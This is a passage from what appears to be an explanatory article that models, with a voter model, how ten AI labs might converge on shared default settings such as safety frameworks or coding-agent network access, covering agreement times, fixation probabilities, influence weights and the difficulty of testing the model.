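| Labs | Large-network formula | Exact average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 rounds | 1.75 rounds | 58% too high |
| 10 | 6.9 rounds | 5.8 rounds | 19% too high |
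| 100 | 69.3 rounds | 68.1 rounds | 2% too high |

For ten labs, the error is small compared with the random variation. The exact average is 5.8 rounds, with a standard deviation of 4.5. With quarterly reviews, agreement would take about a year and a half on average, though neither a few months nor three years would be unusual.

Chance also matters more than moderate differences in merit. Suppose one of the ten labs adopts a safer default that labs drop 5% more readily than the older setting. The safer default then has a 7.9% probability of spreading to all ten, compared with 10% if labs dropped both settings equally readily.

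A single lab's habits can matter far more in a group of ten than in a network of thousands. If one of the ten labs reviews its settings a tenth as often as the others do, its influence weight rises from 10% to 53%, even though it has the same number of links. A formula based only on the number of links would still give it a weight of 10%.

Ten labs with two possible settings each have only 1,024 combinations of settings, so a computer can solve the voter model exactly for any set of links. The links are harder to determine, because there are 90 possible one-way links among ten labs, and a researcher would need to estimate how often each lab looks at each of the others. The list of labs also changes through mergers and new entrants, possibly before the existing labs agree.

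The results would also be hard to test, because a fixation probability describes many repetitions and the industry has only one history. To tell whether a lab has an influence weight of 10% or 20%, a researcher would have to follow about 86 defaults that started at that lab, each until every lab had adopted it or none used it. That sample would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Safety frameworks provide one such case at most. Smaller settings, such as network access for coding agents, change much more often, and the labs' changelogs already give dates for many of those changes.
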